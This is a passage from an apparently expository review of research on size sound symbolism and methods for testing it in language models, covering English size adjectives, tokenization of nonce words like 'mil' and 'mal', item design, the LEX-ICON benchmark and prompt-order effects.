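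Hearing probably contributes as well. *The bouba–kiki effect in persons with prelingual auditory deprivation* reports a weaker effect in people with severe to profound hearing loss, although they still performed above chance. Those who had used a hearing device before 23 months of age did better as adults. *The size and shape of sound* (2025), a review of research on how people match sounds to sizes and shapes, argues that acoustics alone are often enough to explain the matches and that many appeals to mouth movements are unnecessary.

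Findings about shape do not necessarily apply to size. In a second experiment by Knoeferle and colleagues, people rated the same 100 syllables for roundness. Syllables that seemed large also tended to seem round (correlation 0.61), and F2 influenced both judgments. But F1, which reflects how open the mouth is, affected size judgments and had little effect on shape judgments. The studies of chicks and deaf participants make it more plausible that the mil/mal effect could exist without vocabulary, but neither study tested it.

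### Size words in English

Even if size symbolism began outside language, English words could preserve it. Newman did not find it in his word count, but he had included many words only loosely related to size. In *Size sound symbolism in the English lexicon*, Winter and Perlman (2021) instead collected adjectives that directly describe size, such as "tiny" and "gargantuan". They kept only one word from each group of related words and removed endings such as the "-y" in "tiny", which could have inflated the count of "i" sounds. This left 34 adjectives for large and 18 for small.

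| Sound | Share of large adjectives | Share of small adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| "i" as in "teensy" | 3% | 28% |
| "i" as in "little" | 18% | 39% |
| "a" as in "large" | 26% | 0% |
| "t" | 38% | 61% |

The vowels follow the pattern Sapir's participants showed, but the percentages come from small word counts. For example, the 28% in the first row represents five words.

Winter and Perlman then tested whether a computer program could tell from an adjective's sounds whether it meant large or small. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each built from a random sample of the data and checked on words left out of that sample. The program was wrong about 23% of the time. Most of the adjectives mean large, so always answering "large" would have been wrong 35% of the time. When the program had only the vowels or only the consonants, its error rate rose to about 35%, no better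 than always answering "large". The vowel contrast in "mil" and "mal" is therefore present in English size adjectives, but it is too weak to sort them without the consonants.

The vowel pattern disappeared in the wider vocabulary. Winter and Perlman took 2,667 nouns, verbs and adjectives that people had rated for the size of what they describe, and split them into halves by rating. The program now misclassified 42% of them, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its most useful sound was "r", and neither of the "i" vowels helped. They concluded that size symbolism in English is restricted to size adjectives, and suggested that nouns such as "grape" and "tractor" have too many other aspects of meaning for size to shape their sounds.

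de Zubicaray, Arciuli and colleagues (2023), in *Non-arbitrary mappings between size and sound of English words*, found a stronger relation in ratings from the same source. They kept 2,924 words on whose size the raters broadly agreed, and considered length, stress and general types of sound as well as individual sounds. Eighteen such features together explained about 20% of the variation in the ratings. The number of syllables had the clearest effect, with each additional syllable raising the predicted size by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Each high vowel lowered it by only 0.11 points.

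These results are compatible with Winter and Perlman's. English words for large and small things differ somewhat in form, but mostly in ways other than the vowel. The link between length and size cannot affect a minimal pair such as "mil" and "mal", because the two words are the same length.

### Vowels in real words

If vowels suggest size whenever people encounter them, they might also affect how people understand ordinary words. Sidhu and Pexman (2023), in *Is a boat bigger than a ship?*, tested this with 80 one-syllable nouns. The vowel fitted the object's size in half of the nouns, such as "flea" and "boat", but not in the rest, such as "wasp" and "ship". Participants pressed a button to indicate whether each object would fit inside a bucket. Forty-eight people heard the words, and another 44 read them.

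People were neither faster nor more accurate when the vowel fitted the object. To see whether the experiments had merely missed an effect, Sidhu and Pexman calculated what percentage of the most credible values for the difference in speed were too small to matter. The figure was 93% for both experiments combined. The evidence was less conclusive for accuracy, where the figure was about 44% in each experiment. The task could detect other subtle influences, because listeners responded faster when the left button meant "small" and the right one "large", an arrangement that people find more natural.

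These experiments don't measure how common the pattern is in English, because Sidhu and Pexman chose equal numbers of fitting and unfitting words. The results do suggest that when people know a word's meaning, its vowel has little influence on their quick judgments.

Nonce words give a different result. In *Size Sound Symbolism Modulates Linguistic Processing*, Glim and Rummer (2025) showed participants small or large unfamiliar objects, followed by invented names containing "i" or "a", and recorded their brains' electrical activity. Names that fitted the object's size produced a smaller N400, a brain response that tends to be larger when a word is unexpected in its context. The difference was clearest for small objects. This makes it less likely that the association exists only when people must choose between two words.

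### What a text-only model can draw on

A person taking Sapir's test can use the sound of the two words, the feeling of saying them, any patterns learned from English and perhaps an inherited tendency, while a text-only model has only writing to draw on.

The sound patterns in size adjectives are harder to see in writing. In American pronunciation, "colossal" and "whopping" contain the "a" of "father", spelled with an "o". "Giant" contains the letter "i" but not the vowel of "teensy". A model that relied only on letters would find a different pattern from the one Winter and Perlman measured.

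Besides vocabulary, text contains descriptions of sounds and invented names. People write that mice squeak and bears growl, and phoneticians sometimes describe front vowels as "bright" and back vowels as "dark". Winter and Perlman cite a study which found that, in the Japanese video game Pokémon, the names of larger creatures tended to contain more voiced consonants such as "d" and "g". A model trained on such names could learn to connect certain spellings with size.

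## How a nonce word reaches a model: tokens, look-alike words, transcription and sound

When someone types "mal" into a chatbot, the model receives a number or a short series of numbers instead of the three letters. This matters for the mil/mal test because two words that differ by one letter, and so look like a minimal pair to the researcher, may have no numbers in common.

### How a tokenizer cuts up a nonce word

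A program called a tokenizer does the conversion. Developers build it before they train the model, often with a method called byte-pair encoding. They take a large body of text, treat each character as a unit, and find the most frequent pair of neighbouring units. They merge that pair into a new unit and repeat the process until they have as many tokens as they want, typically tens of thousands or more. The tokenizer then applies the same merges, in the same order, to any new text.

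Suppose the list contains these three merges, in this order:

1. i + l → il
2. z + a → za
3. a + l → al

The tokenizer starts with "zil" as z, i, l, and merge 1 joins the last two letters to give "z" and "il". Merge 1 doesn't apply to "zal", so merge 2 joins z and a into "za". Merge 3 can't then join a and l, because the a is already part of "za", and the word ends up as "za" and "l". The two words share no tokens, so the carrier z_l is lost. If merges 2 and 3 were swapped, "zal" would become "z" and "al", splitting in the same place as "zil". The order of the merges depends on how often each pair of letters occurred in the text, not on the size of tables.

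Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, illustrate the same effect with the string "abcd", which splits into "a" and "bcd" under one order of merges and into "ab" and "cd" under another. Spaces also matter, because many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word's first token. "Mal" can therefore be one token at the start of a line, another inside a sentence and a third directly after a quotation mark.

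In byte-pair encoding, a string becomes a single token only if it was frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer. If "mal" is one token, it is hardly a nonce word for the model, because it probably appeared many times in the training data, either in other languages or as part of longer words. A rarer string such as "zal" is more likely to be split into pieces, but short pieces also appear in other contexts, sometimes as words. For example, "il" means "the" in Italian and "he" in French.

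### How a model can know the letters inside a token

For each token, the model stores an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts according to the contexts in which the token appears. This process does not give the model the token's spelling. If "mil" and "mal" are tokens 4,071 and 9,318, those IDs don't show that both words begin with "m".

Embeddings nevertheless come to contain information about letters. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained a small classifier to decide from a token's embedding whether the token contained a given letter. On a scale where guessing gives about 50, the classifier scored 93.7 with embeddings from GPT-J, an open model released in 2021, and 48.4 with random numbers in their place.

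Sato and Sasano think the published score is too high because, by their reading of the letter-by-letter results, it matches the score for the letter "z" alone. They also point out that long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a classifier could do well by detecting length. When they compared tokens of equal length and covered the whole alphabet, the classifier was right 84.0% of the time for GPT-J and 75.5% for the older GPT-2. In a small model they trained, the classifier did much better on tokens of up to three letters (80.4%) than on those of seven or more (62.3%), which is encouraging for probes that use words as short as "mil".

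Part of this information comes from grammar. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that about 12% of American English words contain a "y", compared with 85% of adverbs, so a model that learns to treat "quickly" as an adverb can partly infer its spelling. The tokenizer is another source. Sato and Sasano trained a model on text in which they had replaced every letter at random, so that no word kept a stable spelling. The classifier still reached 58.2%, because the merge rules make some tokens more likely than others to follow a given token. When they used whole words as tokens instead, it fell to 50.0%.

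English spelling also helps. In another experiment, the researchers cut every word into three-letter pieces. The classifier did no better than chance (50.1%) on pieces that began a word but reached 80.3% on later pieces, because the letters before a piece limit what can come next.

Their result on meaning is the most relevant to nonce words. Sato and Sasano gave each word a fixed random spelling, so that "she" might always appear as "wij". This preserved sentence structure but removed any connection between spelling and meaning. With whole words as tokens, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 50.0%, so everything this small model had learned about letters came from links between how words are spelled and how people use them, such as the "sl" in "slip", "slide" and "slope". A nonce-word probe looks for the same kind of link, but in a model that uses word pieces, these links are one of several sources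 of spelling knowledge.

A classifier can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it when choosing between two words. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that when a model spells out a token, it takes the first letter directly from the embedding and relies increasingly on later stages of computation for the rest. "Mil" and "mal" differ only in their second letter. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) proposes supplying spelling more directly, by averaging a token's ordinary embedding with another computed from up to 16 bytes of its spelling (a plain English letter takes one byte). A model built this way would receive the vowel however the tokenizer split the word.

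### What "mil" and "mal" resemble

Even a model that registers every letter may judge the words by their look-alikes, and both halves of Sapir's pair have many.

| Word | Look-alike words | Possible pull |
|---|---|---|
| mil | millimetre, millilitre | small |
| mil | million, mile, Spanish "mil" (thousand) | large |
| mal | small, minimal, German "schmal" (narrow) | small |
| mal | mall, maximal | large |
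| mal | malpractice, Spanish and French "mal" (bad, badly) | bad, with no fixed size |

The table doesn't show which way these words would push a particular model, because that depends on how often each word appeared in its training data and how closely the model associates it with the item. Either preference could come from a look-alike word, such as "mall" for "mal" or "million" for "mil". A model might also have a real leaning toward "a" but not show it, because "small" and "minimal" pulled the other way. Either answer on this pair alone is therefore weak evidence about vowels.

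A model can draw on other languages even when the question is in English. In *Examining Chat GPT with nonwords and machine psycholinguistic techniques* (Vitevitch, 2025), ChatGPT received 20 two-syllable Spanish words and had to name a word that sounded similar to each. It tended to answer with Spanish words unless the instruction asked for English ones.

Vitevitch also asked ChatGPT to define 52 English words that have fallen out of use, such as "upknocking", the job of waking people in the morning. Most English speakers today would take these for nonce words, but ChatGPT defined 36 correctly. It responded that it did not recognise another 11 and defined the remaining five wrongly. It based its definition of "zoldering", an old insult, on the Dutch word "zolder" and suggested work on an attic. It treated "lagam" as a form of a Tagalog verb, and defined "flothery", which once meant slovenly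 but showy, as light and airy, like fluff or froth. Five errors are not many, and asking for a definition invites such guesses more than asking about size does. Still, the errors show that a model can give an unfamiliar string a meaning through a familiar word, which need not be English.

### Replacement pairs and their own look-alikes

*With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear* uses six replacement pairs, each with a different first consonant. If a model chooses the "a" word in all six, resemblance to "mall" or "million" can't explain the result. However, these pairs also have look-alikes in several languages.

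| Pair | Look-alikes of the first word | Look-alikes of the second word |
|---|---|---|
| Dil/Dal | Hindi "dil" (heart) | Dutch and Swedish "dal" (valley) |
| Zil/Zal | zillion, zilch | Dutch "zal" (will) |
| Geel/Gaal | Dutch "geel" (yellow) | the surname Van Gaal |
| Beel/Baal | "beel", a lake-like wetland in Bengal | the god Baal |
| Weel/Waal | wee | the Waal, a large Dutch river |
| Leel/Laal | eel | Hindi "laal" (red) |

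Most of these look-alikes are harmless, because yellow and red have no size. The worst case is "Weel", which contains "wee" and is paired with "Waal", the name of a big river. Weel/Waal was one of two pairs on which GPT-4 agreed with people more than 90% of the time. The other was Zil/Zal, where "zillion" should have pushed the model toward the wrong answer, so look-alikes cannot easily account for both results.

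The six pairs also share features that a new first consonant cannot change. All of them end in "l", so the "a" words resemble "tall", "small" and "colossal". Four pairs contrast "ee" with "aa". English often uses "ee", including in "teeny" and "wee", whereas "aa" is rare and makes a word look foreign. A model could respond to that difference without associating vowels with size.

Pronunciation is uncertain too. The human participants in the same study saw the words only in writing and may have pronounced them differently, as the paper acknowledges. Some readers will rhyme "zal" with "pal", whose vowel is pronounced further forward in the mouth than the "a" of "father".

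### People also read nonce words through real ones

Comparing a model with people does not remove the problem, because people also use look-alikes, as Fox's observers did when they named drawings. Words with related meanings often resemble each other even when they have no common origin, so it makes sense to guess an unknown word's meaning from similar words. "Gurgle", for instance, sounds like "gargle" and "burble". *Not just form, not just meaning* found that people tend to learn an English word earlier when similar words give a coherent impression of its meaning, which suggests that learners make such guesses.

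People can therefore agree about a nonce word without any sound symbolism. Davis, Morrow and Lupyan (2019), in *What Does a Horgous Look Like?*, asked one group of people to draw creatures with names such as "horgous", "keex" and "cougzer". Other people, shown a drawing and four names, picked the right name more often than chance. Some of this agreement may come from the sounds, but "cougzer" is also "cougar" with a "z" added and the "a" changed to "e", and a person asked to draw one might well start from a cougar.

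Preziosi and Coane (2017), in *Remembering that big things sound big*, tested whether this explanation holds for size. They chose 100 nonce words of five letters. Half consisted mostly of sounds that earlier research had linked with large things, such as "b", "g" and "o", and half mostly of "small" sounds, such as "f", "s" and "i". Each had one to three real words as close neighbours in spelling. "Blomp", for example, might seem large because it resembles "blimp".

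In the first experiment, 350 people each rated ten of the words by moving a slider between "small" and "large". On a hidden scale from 0 to 100, the "large" words averaged 50.1 and the "small" ones 38.5, although the ratings of individual words overlapped a good deal. In a later experiment, people gave the first word each item brought to mind. Preziosi and Coane concluded from the answers that neighbours such as "blimp" did not produce the effect.

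This is good evidence that look-alikes do not fully explain people's responses, but less direct evidence about vowels, because the two groups of words differed in their consonants too. A look-alike might also influence a person who never writes it down. The result does not carry over to language models, whose training data contains far more words in far more languages than any participant knows.

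### Building better items

A researcher cannot find a pair of nonce words with no associations, but can use the following rules to build a set of pairs whose associations are unlikely to correlate with the vowel.

1. Use many carriers for each vowel contrast, and vary the consonants on both sides of the vowel. Carriers count as separate evidence, while repetitions of one pair do not. Suppose that a model's average preference for the "a" word is 0.60 and that the preference varies between carriers with a standard deviation of 0.20. The uncertainty of the average is 0.20 divided by the square root of the number of carriers. With six carriers this is 0.08, so 0.60 is barely distinguishable from the neutral 0.50. With 100 carriers it is 0.02, and the preference is clear. Asking about "mil" and "mal" a thousand times would give a very precise measurement of one pair.

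2. Screen the words against lists in several languages, including names and abbreviations. The lists should cover at least the main languages on which the model was trained. An exact match is the easiest problem to find, so the search should also cover real words that differ by one letter and real words inside the item, such as the "wee" in "weel".

3. Run both words through the tokenizer of every model in the study, inside the exact question, with its spaces, capitals and quotation marks. Keep pairs that have the same number of tokens and a cut in the same place. A pair that passes for one model may fail for another.

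4. Match the frequency of letters and letter pairs as far as possible. *Costs and Benefits of Native Language Similarity for Non-native Word Learning* shows how to do this on a large scale. Its authors generated 10,000 random nonce words, had a speech program work out how an American would pronounce them, and scored each word by how common its pairs of letters and pairs of sounds are in English.

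5. Ask the model to define each item, as Vitevitch did, and drop any word for which it offers a meaning. This will catch only the associations that the model reports, so it cannot replace the word lists.

The two vowels cannot be matched for letter frequency. English uses "a" more often than "i", so a model might favour "mal" because its vowel is more common. Adding pairs with "u" helps separate this preference from size symbolism, because "u" is rarer than "i" but Newman's participants judged it to be larger. When asked to name the larger object, a model that prefers common letters would choose "mal" over "mil" and "mil" over "mul", whereas one with human-like size symbolism would choose both "mal" and "mul" over "mil".

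### LEX-ICON: 2,930 constructed words

The largest set of items built on some of these principles is part of LEX-ICON, a collection that Jeong, Lee and colleagues used to test models that accept both text and sound (*Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, 2025). LEX-ICON contains 8,052 real words that imitate sounds or sensations, such as "whizz", and 2,930 nonce words.

Each nonce word has the form consonant, vowel, consonant, vowel. Using 15 consonants and four vowels gives 3,600 combinations. Jeong and colleagues removed those that matched the pronunciation of a word in English, French, Japanese or Korean, which left 3,108. They then removed those that Google's text-to-speech program mispronounced. They did not check Spanish or Hindi, and they did not exclude words that only come close to a real one.

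To score the models' answers, the researchers needed to know which words ought to seem big. Nobody rated the 2,930 words. Instead, Jeong and colleagues calculated the labels from an earlier study by Sidhu, Vigliocco and Pexman, who had asked people to rate other nonce words on 25 scales, such as big to small and sharp to round. That study estimated how far each category of sound moves the average rating on each scale. To label a new word, Jeong and colleagues averaged the values of its four sounds. If a voiced stop such as "b" added 0.2 toward "big" and a back vowel added 0.4 (invented figures), a word with two of each would score

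(0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.3.

Discarding scores close to neutral left 894 "big" words and 793 "small" ones on the size scale, and no words on six of the 25 scales.

The labels are therefore predictions about people, based on the assumption that each sound contributes the same amount wherever it occurs in the word. They also combine consonants with vowels, so a model could do well on size by using the consonants alone. The labels divide vowels only into front and back, so they cannot be used to test whether tongue height matters.

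For each question, the model had to choose between the two ends of a scale. Jeong and colleagues scored the answers with macro-F1, which averages a model's separate scores on the "big" words and the "small" words. Guessing scores about 0.50, but giving the same answer every time scores only about 0.33, so a score well below 0.50 doesn't necessarily mean that a model has the association backwards.

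Averaged over four models and three forms of input, the scores for nonce words were above 0.50 on 13 of the 19 remaining scales, or 68.4%. For the real words the figure was 84.2%. The size scores for the nonce words varied a great deal with the form of the input:

| Model | Ordinary spelling | Spaced IPA | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
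| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

IPA is the International Phonetic Alphabet, and the spaced version puts a space between the symbols. The smallest model scored 0.32 with ordinary spelling, which is what a model would score if it answered "small" almost every time.

Jeong and colleagues emphasise that models did better on size with audio than with spelling. They connect this with evidence from Knoeferle and colleagues that people judge size from a vowel's resonances. Audio did beat spelling in three of the four models, but the average audio score is close to chance, and spaced IPA also beat audio in three models. If access to the resonances mattered most, written symbols should not have done better than sound.

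For the real words, ordinary spelling gave the best average score on size. GPT-4o scored 0.82 on them and 0.59 on the spelled nonce words. A model can recall what "whizz" means, an advantage that nonce words are supposed to remove.

Ten graduate students answered a sample of the same questions from recordings. Their score on size, for real and nonce words together, was 0.61. Jeong and colleagues compared the students' scores across the scales with those of each model. The highest correlation was 0.579, for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and the published scores give the same value for nonce words in spaced IPA. This model tended to do well on the scales on which the students did well, but the correlation doesn't show that they gave the same answers to the same words. It is also the highest of 24 correlations (four models, two groups of words, three forms of input), so it is likely to overstate the similarity.

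Finally, the researchers examined attention in the same Qwen model, which determines how strongly each part of the input affects the processing of another. For each sound in a word, they measured how attention was split between the two possible answers. With nonce words in spaced IPA, the model linked "a" more with "big" and "i" more with "small", as people do. But across all scales, the expected answer's share averaged only 0.523, and 0.506 for audio, where 0.5 is an even split. The analysis included only questions the model had answered correctly, which favours cases where the sounds and the answer already agreed.

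### What each form of input controls for

Nearly all the words in a model's training data are in ordinary spelling, so it is the natural choice for testing what a model has learned from everyday writing. However, it controls for none of the problems described above. LEX-ICON adds another problem, because Jeong and colleagues chose spellings that a speech program would pronounce correctly, and some of these happen to contain English words. One syllable is spelled "though", and the item "laythey" consists of "lay" and "they". These English words may have contributed to the low scores for spelling.

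Writing a nonce word in IPA fixes its pronunciation. A reader can rhyme "mal" with "pal" or with "doll", but /mɑl/ allows only one vowel. However, a tokenizer can still merge neighbouring symbols if no spaces separate them, and a transcription can still look like an existing word. For example, /mil/, which stands for the sound of "meal", is spelled the same as the written word "mil".

Spaces between the symbols prevent merges across sounds, so each sound has at least one token of its own. This keeps the carrier intact and makes it harder for the model to recognise a familiar word. However, IPA appears mostly in dictionaries and in writing about language, including articles on sound symbolism in which /i/ and /a/ stand close to "small" and "large". Models may therefore score well on spaced IPA because of what they learned from linguists' writing. LEX-ICON has neither IPA without spaces nor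 ordinary letters with them ("m a l"), so it cannot show whether the symbols or the spaces made the difference. A study could test this easily by adding both.

Audio removes spelling and the effects of letter frequency and text tokens in the item itself, but it adds the other properties of a recording. The Qwen models divide sound into 40-millisecond steps, so a longer vowel takes up more of the input, and people tend to judge longer vowels as larger. Words can also sound alike, as a spoken "mal" and "moll" do. Above all, a model that accepts audio has learned from recordings, so its success on spoken words cannot show that a model could acquire size symbolism from writing alone.

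## Putting the question and reading the answer

Once a researcher has suitable nonce words and a way to present them, they must decide what to ask the model and what to record as its answer. A poor choice in either can produce a false size effect or hide a real one.

### Three ways to ask

Sapir's forced choice between two words is easy to score and can pick up weak leanings, but it only shows how the words compare with each other. *Assessing sound symbolism* (De Carolis, Marsico and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with consonants and shapes. Suppose people match "d" with a round shape when the alternative is "t", and with a spiky shape when the alternative is "n". Neither answer predicts what they would do with "d" alone, and an answer to Sapir's pair likewise doesn't predict what they would do with "a" or "i" alone.

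With a rating scale, the model judges one word at a time. In *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters*, Zhao (2026) had three models rate 8,714 nonce words from 0 to 100 on size and eight other qualities, then subtracted one rating from the other within each minimal pair, such as "brev" and "brov". The two words never appeared together, so nothing in the question drew attention to the vowel, and the models had no first or second option to favour. But a model may give nearly every word the same middling number. People do something similar, so Preziosi and Coane left the numbers off their slider to keep participants from easily remembering a rating and repeating it.

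In free description, the question doesn't mention size. Preziosi and Coane had a second group define each of their 100 nonce words as if it named a product, then coded the size of the things described. A model can do the same task, and whoever codes its descriptions should not know which word prompted each one. If it described larger things for "a" words than for "i" words, the question could not have suggested the answer. But many descriptions will give no clear size, and a null result would be hard to interpret. When Bentley and Varon let people say whatever a sound brought to mind, nobody mentioned size, yet the same kind of sounds produced a four-to-one preference in a forced choice.

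### The word and the probabilities behind it

For a forced choice, a researcher can record the word that the model prints or compare the probabilities of the two words. The corresponding figure for a rating scale is the expected rating, the average of all points on the scale, weighted by the probability the model gives to each:

E = Σ k·p(k) / Σ p(k)

Here k is a point on the scale, p(k) is the probability that the model gives to that number as its next token, and both sums run over the whole scale. The following probabilities are invented:

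| Rating | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very small) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 (very large) | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Expected rating | 2.40 | 2.49 |

The expected rating for the first word is 1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.45 + 3 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.05 = 2.40. The most likely rating is 2 for both words, so a model that prints its most likely answer would appear to make no distinction. The expected ratings differ by 0.09. That would mean little for one pair, but a difference of this size in the same direction over 100 carriers would be good evidence of a leaning.

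The probabilities in the table add up to 1, so the denominator changes nothing. In practice, a model also gives some probability to other openings, such as "The". If these had a total probability of 0.20, the first word's four ratings might have probabilities of 0.08, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.04. The numerator would then be 1.92 and the denominator 0.80, so the expected rating would still be 2.40.

Asking the same question many times is another way to find weak leanings. It works only if the model picks its tokens partly at random, which a setting called temperature controls. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token. Zhao used 0.7 and averaged five ratings per word, because repeated ratings at 0 were identical. Repetition also shows whether the ratings are stable. When Zhao ran the same procedure on OLMo 2 13B, an open model, one set of ratings barely correlated with another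 (0.03), so the average ratings were mostly noise.

Reading the probabilities is much more efficient than sampling ratings. In the invented example, the average of five sampled ratings for the first word would typically differ from the mean of 2.40 by about 0.33, far more than the difference of 0.09 between the words.

Some companies don't let customers see the probabilities, however, and some services return only the few most likely tokens. Kowalczyk, who asked three models to guess from a nonce adjective how large a jewel was, obtained the top five. Five tokens can include every digit on a four-point scale but not on the eight-point scale Kowalczyk also tried. On the longer scale, one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.1, often began its reply with a word or some other non-digit character. When no digit appears among the returned tokens, both sums are zero and the formula has no value. Kowalczyk's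 calculation gave such words a rating of 0, which is below the lowest point on the scale. The eight-point results were left out of the thesis's statistical analysis. It would be better to count these replies as missing and report how many there were.

The formula also requires the rating to be the first thing the model writes. Kowalczyk therefore switched off the written reasoning of the two models that had it. If a model first writes a paragraph concluding that the jewel is probably large, the probability of the digit that follows mostly reflects that paragraph and may be close to 1 even if the original leaning was weak.

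An average rating can hide how a model divides its probability. A word rated 1 or 4 with equal probability has an expected rating of 2.5, the same as a word rated 2 or 3 with equal probability. A study should therefore publish the full distributions as well as the averages.

### Which word comes first

Language models often favour an option because of its place in the question. For example, a hypothetical model with no size association might give 70% of its probability to whichever word comes first. It would seem to prefer "mal" by 70 to 30 if the researcher always wrote "mal or mil", and "mil" by the same margin if the order were reversed. Averaging the results from both orders gives the correct figure of 50% for each word.

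The same order effect can also hide a real preference. Suppose another model gives "mal" a probability of 0.81 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. A researcher who used only the order with "mal" second would report a slight preference for "mil", but "mal" averages 0.63 over both orders.

Averaging printed answers does not help when the habit is very strong. A model that always prints the first option will score exactly 50%, whatever it associates with the vowels. Its probabilities may still contain a trace of a leaning. Suppose "mal" has a probability of 0.99 in first place and 0.03 in second. The plain average is 0.51, which looks like indifference. But the odds for "mal" are 99 to 1 in the first case and about 0.031 to 1 in the second. If first place multiplies a word's odds by some factor and second place divides them by the same factor, the effect of position cancels when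 we multiply the two odds and take the square root:

√(99 × 0.031) ≈ 1.75.

Odds of 1.75 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.64. This correction depends on the assumption about the factor, which a researcher can test on questions with known answers.

If the options carry labels such as A and B, the researcher has to balance those too, because a model may favour "A" wherever it appears. With two word orders and two ways of assigning the labels, each question has four versions. It also helps to ask which word names the smaller thing. A model that simply favours the string "mal" will choose it both times, but a model with a size association will switch words.

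### One question per conversation

A chatbot generates each answer from text that includes its earlier answers. If a researcher asks about "mil" and "mal", gets the answer "mal", and then asks about "zil" and "zal" in the same conversation, the model can continue the pattern instead of responding to the new pair itself. Even its answer to the tenth pair may follow a pattern that the first answer set by chance.

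Sapir had the same worry about the people in his first series. He could not erase their memories, so he mixed many contrasts in his second list. With a model, the researcher should ask each question in a new conversation, including when repeating a pair in the opposite order. This removes the problem as long as the chatbot has no memory feature that carries information between conversations.

Otherwise a significance test may count a single decision as a hundred.

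### The mil/mal test with pictures

In *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear*, Tyler Loakman, Yucheng Li and Chenghua Lin gave the mil/mal test to models that accept both images and text. They tested 2023 and 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Gemini, and three sizes of LLaVA, an open model. These models are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment shows how much the wording of the question can matter.

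The researchers used the image generator DALL-E 3 to make a tiny and a huge version of each of 25 things, including an alien, a chair and a planet. Each picture was supposed to include another object to show scale. The researchers gave the model one picture at a time and had it choose between two names for the thing in it, such as "Mil" and "Mal". They asked each question with the names in both orders and averaged the results. They used seven pairs of names, Sapir's own and the six replacements.

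Ten people with native-level English named the same pictures, and their majority choice was the standard answer. A model's score was the percentage of its choices that matched the majority. The design prevents a model from scoring well just by favoring one name, since a model that always chose "Mal" would tend to agree with people about the huge things and disagree about the tiny ones.

In the standard version, the prompt did not mention size. An "informed" version began by telling the model that the task concerned magnitude symbolism, and defined this as a relationship between a word's sound and its association with size. GPT-4 gave these results:

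| Pair | Agreement among the judges | GPT-4, standard | GPT-4, informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mil/Mal | 0.529 | 50% | 76% |
| Dil/Dal | 0.331 | 55% | 51% |
| Zil/Zal | 0.245 | 58% | 93% |
| Geel/Gaal | 0.577 | 54% | 72% |
| Beel/Baal | 0.560 | 82% | 82% |
| Weel/Waal | 0.541 | 60% | 90% |
| Leel/Laal | 0.580 | 53% | 71% |

The second column gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement.

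Loakman and colleagues report that GPT-4's average over the six replacement pairs rose from 58.5% to 76.5%. The second figure matches the individual scores, but the six standard scores average 60.3%, so the increase was about 16 points, not 18. The change also varied by pair, with Zil/Zal and Weel/Waal gaining 35 and 30 points, Beel/Baal staying the same, and Dil/Dal falling slightly.

The other models scored lower. Gemini's score rose from 52.2% to 61.8%, and the middle-sized LLaVA's from 56.2% to 58.3%. The largest LLaVA scored 50% on every pair with the standard prompt. According to Loakman and colleagues, the LLaVA models clearly preferred whichever name came first, which averages to 50% across both orders. These scores therefore don't show whether LLaVA had a size association.

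The human standard also has weaknesses. The judges agreed with each other least on Zil/Zal, the pair on which GPT-4 agreed with them most, so replacing one or two judges could have changed the majority answer for many of the pictures. The judges also saw the two names in the same order every time. Because each pair had a separate form, they chose between the same two names 50 times in a row, which makes the consistency that worried Sapir more likely.

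Loakman and colleagues concluded that the models had learned the relationship between sound and size but responded to other things in the pictures until the prompt directed them to size. That is plausible, especially because the judges saw tiny and huge versions of the same things as they worked through a form, and could notice that they differed in size. The standard prompt gave the models no such clue, and the informed prompt may have made up for its absence.

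However, it pointed to size and also indicated that the sound of the name mattered. The technical term may even have led GPT-4 to repeat what linguists have written about the effect. A third prompt with an instruction to consider how big the thing was, but no mention of sound, could have separated these possibilities.

Such a hint does not always help. In the paper's parallel experiment on shape, the models chose between names like "Kiki" and "Bouba" for spiky and rounded things. On six less familiar pairs of names, GPT-4 averaged about 47% with the standard prompt and 48% after a similar explanation. Loakman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept because it used so few pairs.

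### Whether the test is implicit

The mil/mal question is only partly an implicit test, because it asks about size openly. It doesn't mention the vowel, but an attentive person or a capable model can see that only the vowel differs between the two words and work out what the researcher wants to know. The informed prompt makes this explicit.

De Carolis and colleagues call such tasks transparent, and review evidence that sound symbolism looks weaker when a task's purpose is harder to see. In one experiment, people learned pairs of nonce words and shapes, then judged whether other pairs followed the same rules. Those whose pairs fitted the usual association were right 53.3% of the time, compared with 50.4% for those whose pairs went against it. In a similar learning experiment, the figures were 57% and 50%. De Carolis and colleagues themselves had people decide whether strings of letters in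 round or spiky frames were real words, and found no significant sound-symbolic effect. These experiments all concern shape, and learning tasks have a different scale from preference tasks, so the percentages are not directly comparable with Sapir's 80%. Still, the results suggest that a forced choice may exaggerate how strongly people make the association in ordinary life.

Psychologists who want a less direct measure often use reaction times. Parise and Spence (2012), in *Audiovisual crossmodal correspondences and sound symbolism*, adapted the Implicit Association Test for this purpose. A participant sees or hears one item at a time and identifies it by pressing one of two keys. With Sapir's words, "mil" might share a key with a small figure and "mal" with a large one in one block of trials, with the pairing reversed in another. The experimenter never asks whether "mil" suits small things,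 and every item has a correct answer. If people still respond faster when "mil" and the small figure share a key, the two must be linked in some way that affects the task.

Parise and Spence ran five such experiments, each with ten people and a different match between sounds and visual features. *Examining the automaticity and symmetry of sound–shape correspondences* (Chen and Huang, 2023) reports that the effects were reliable and similar in size in all five. The effects appeared even in the fastest fifth of responses, which suggests that people did not need to work out the matches.

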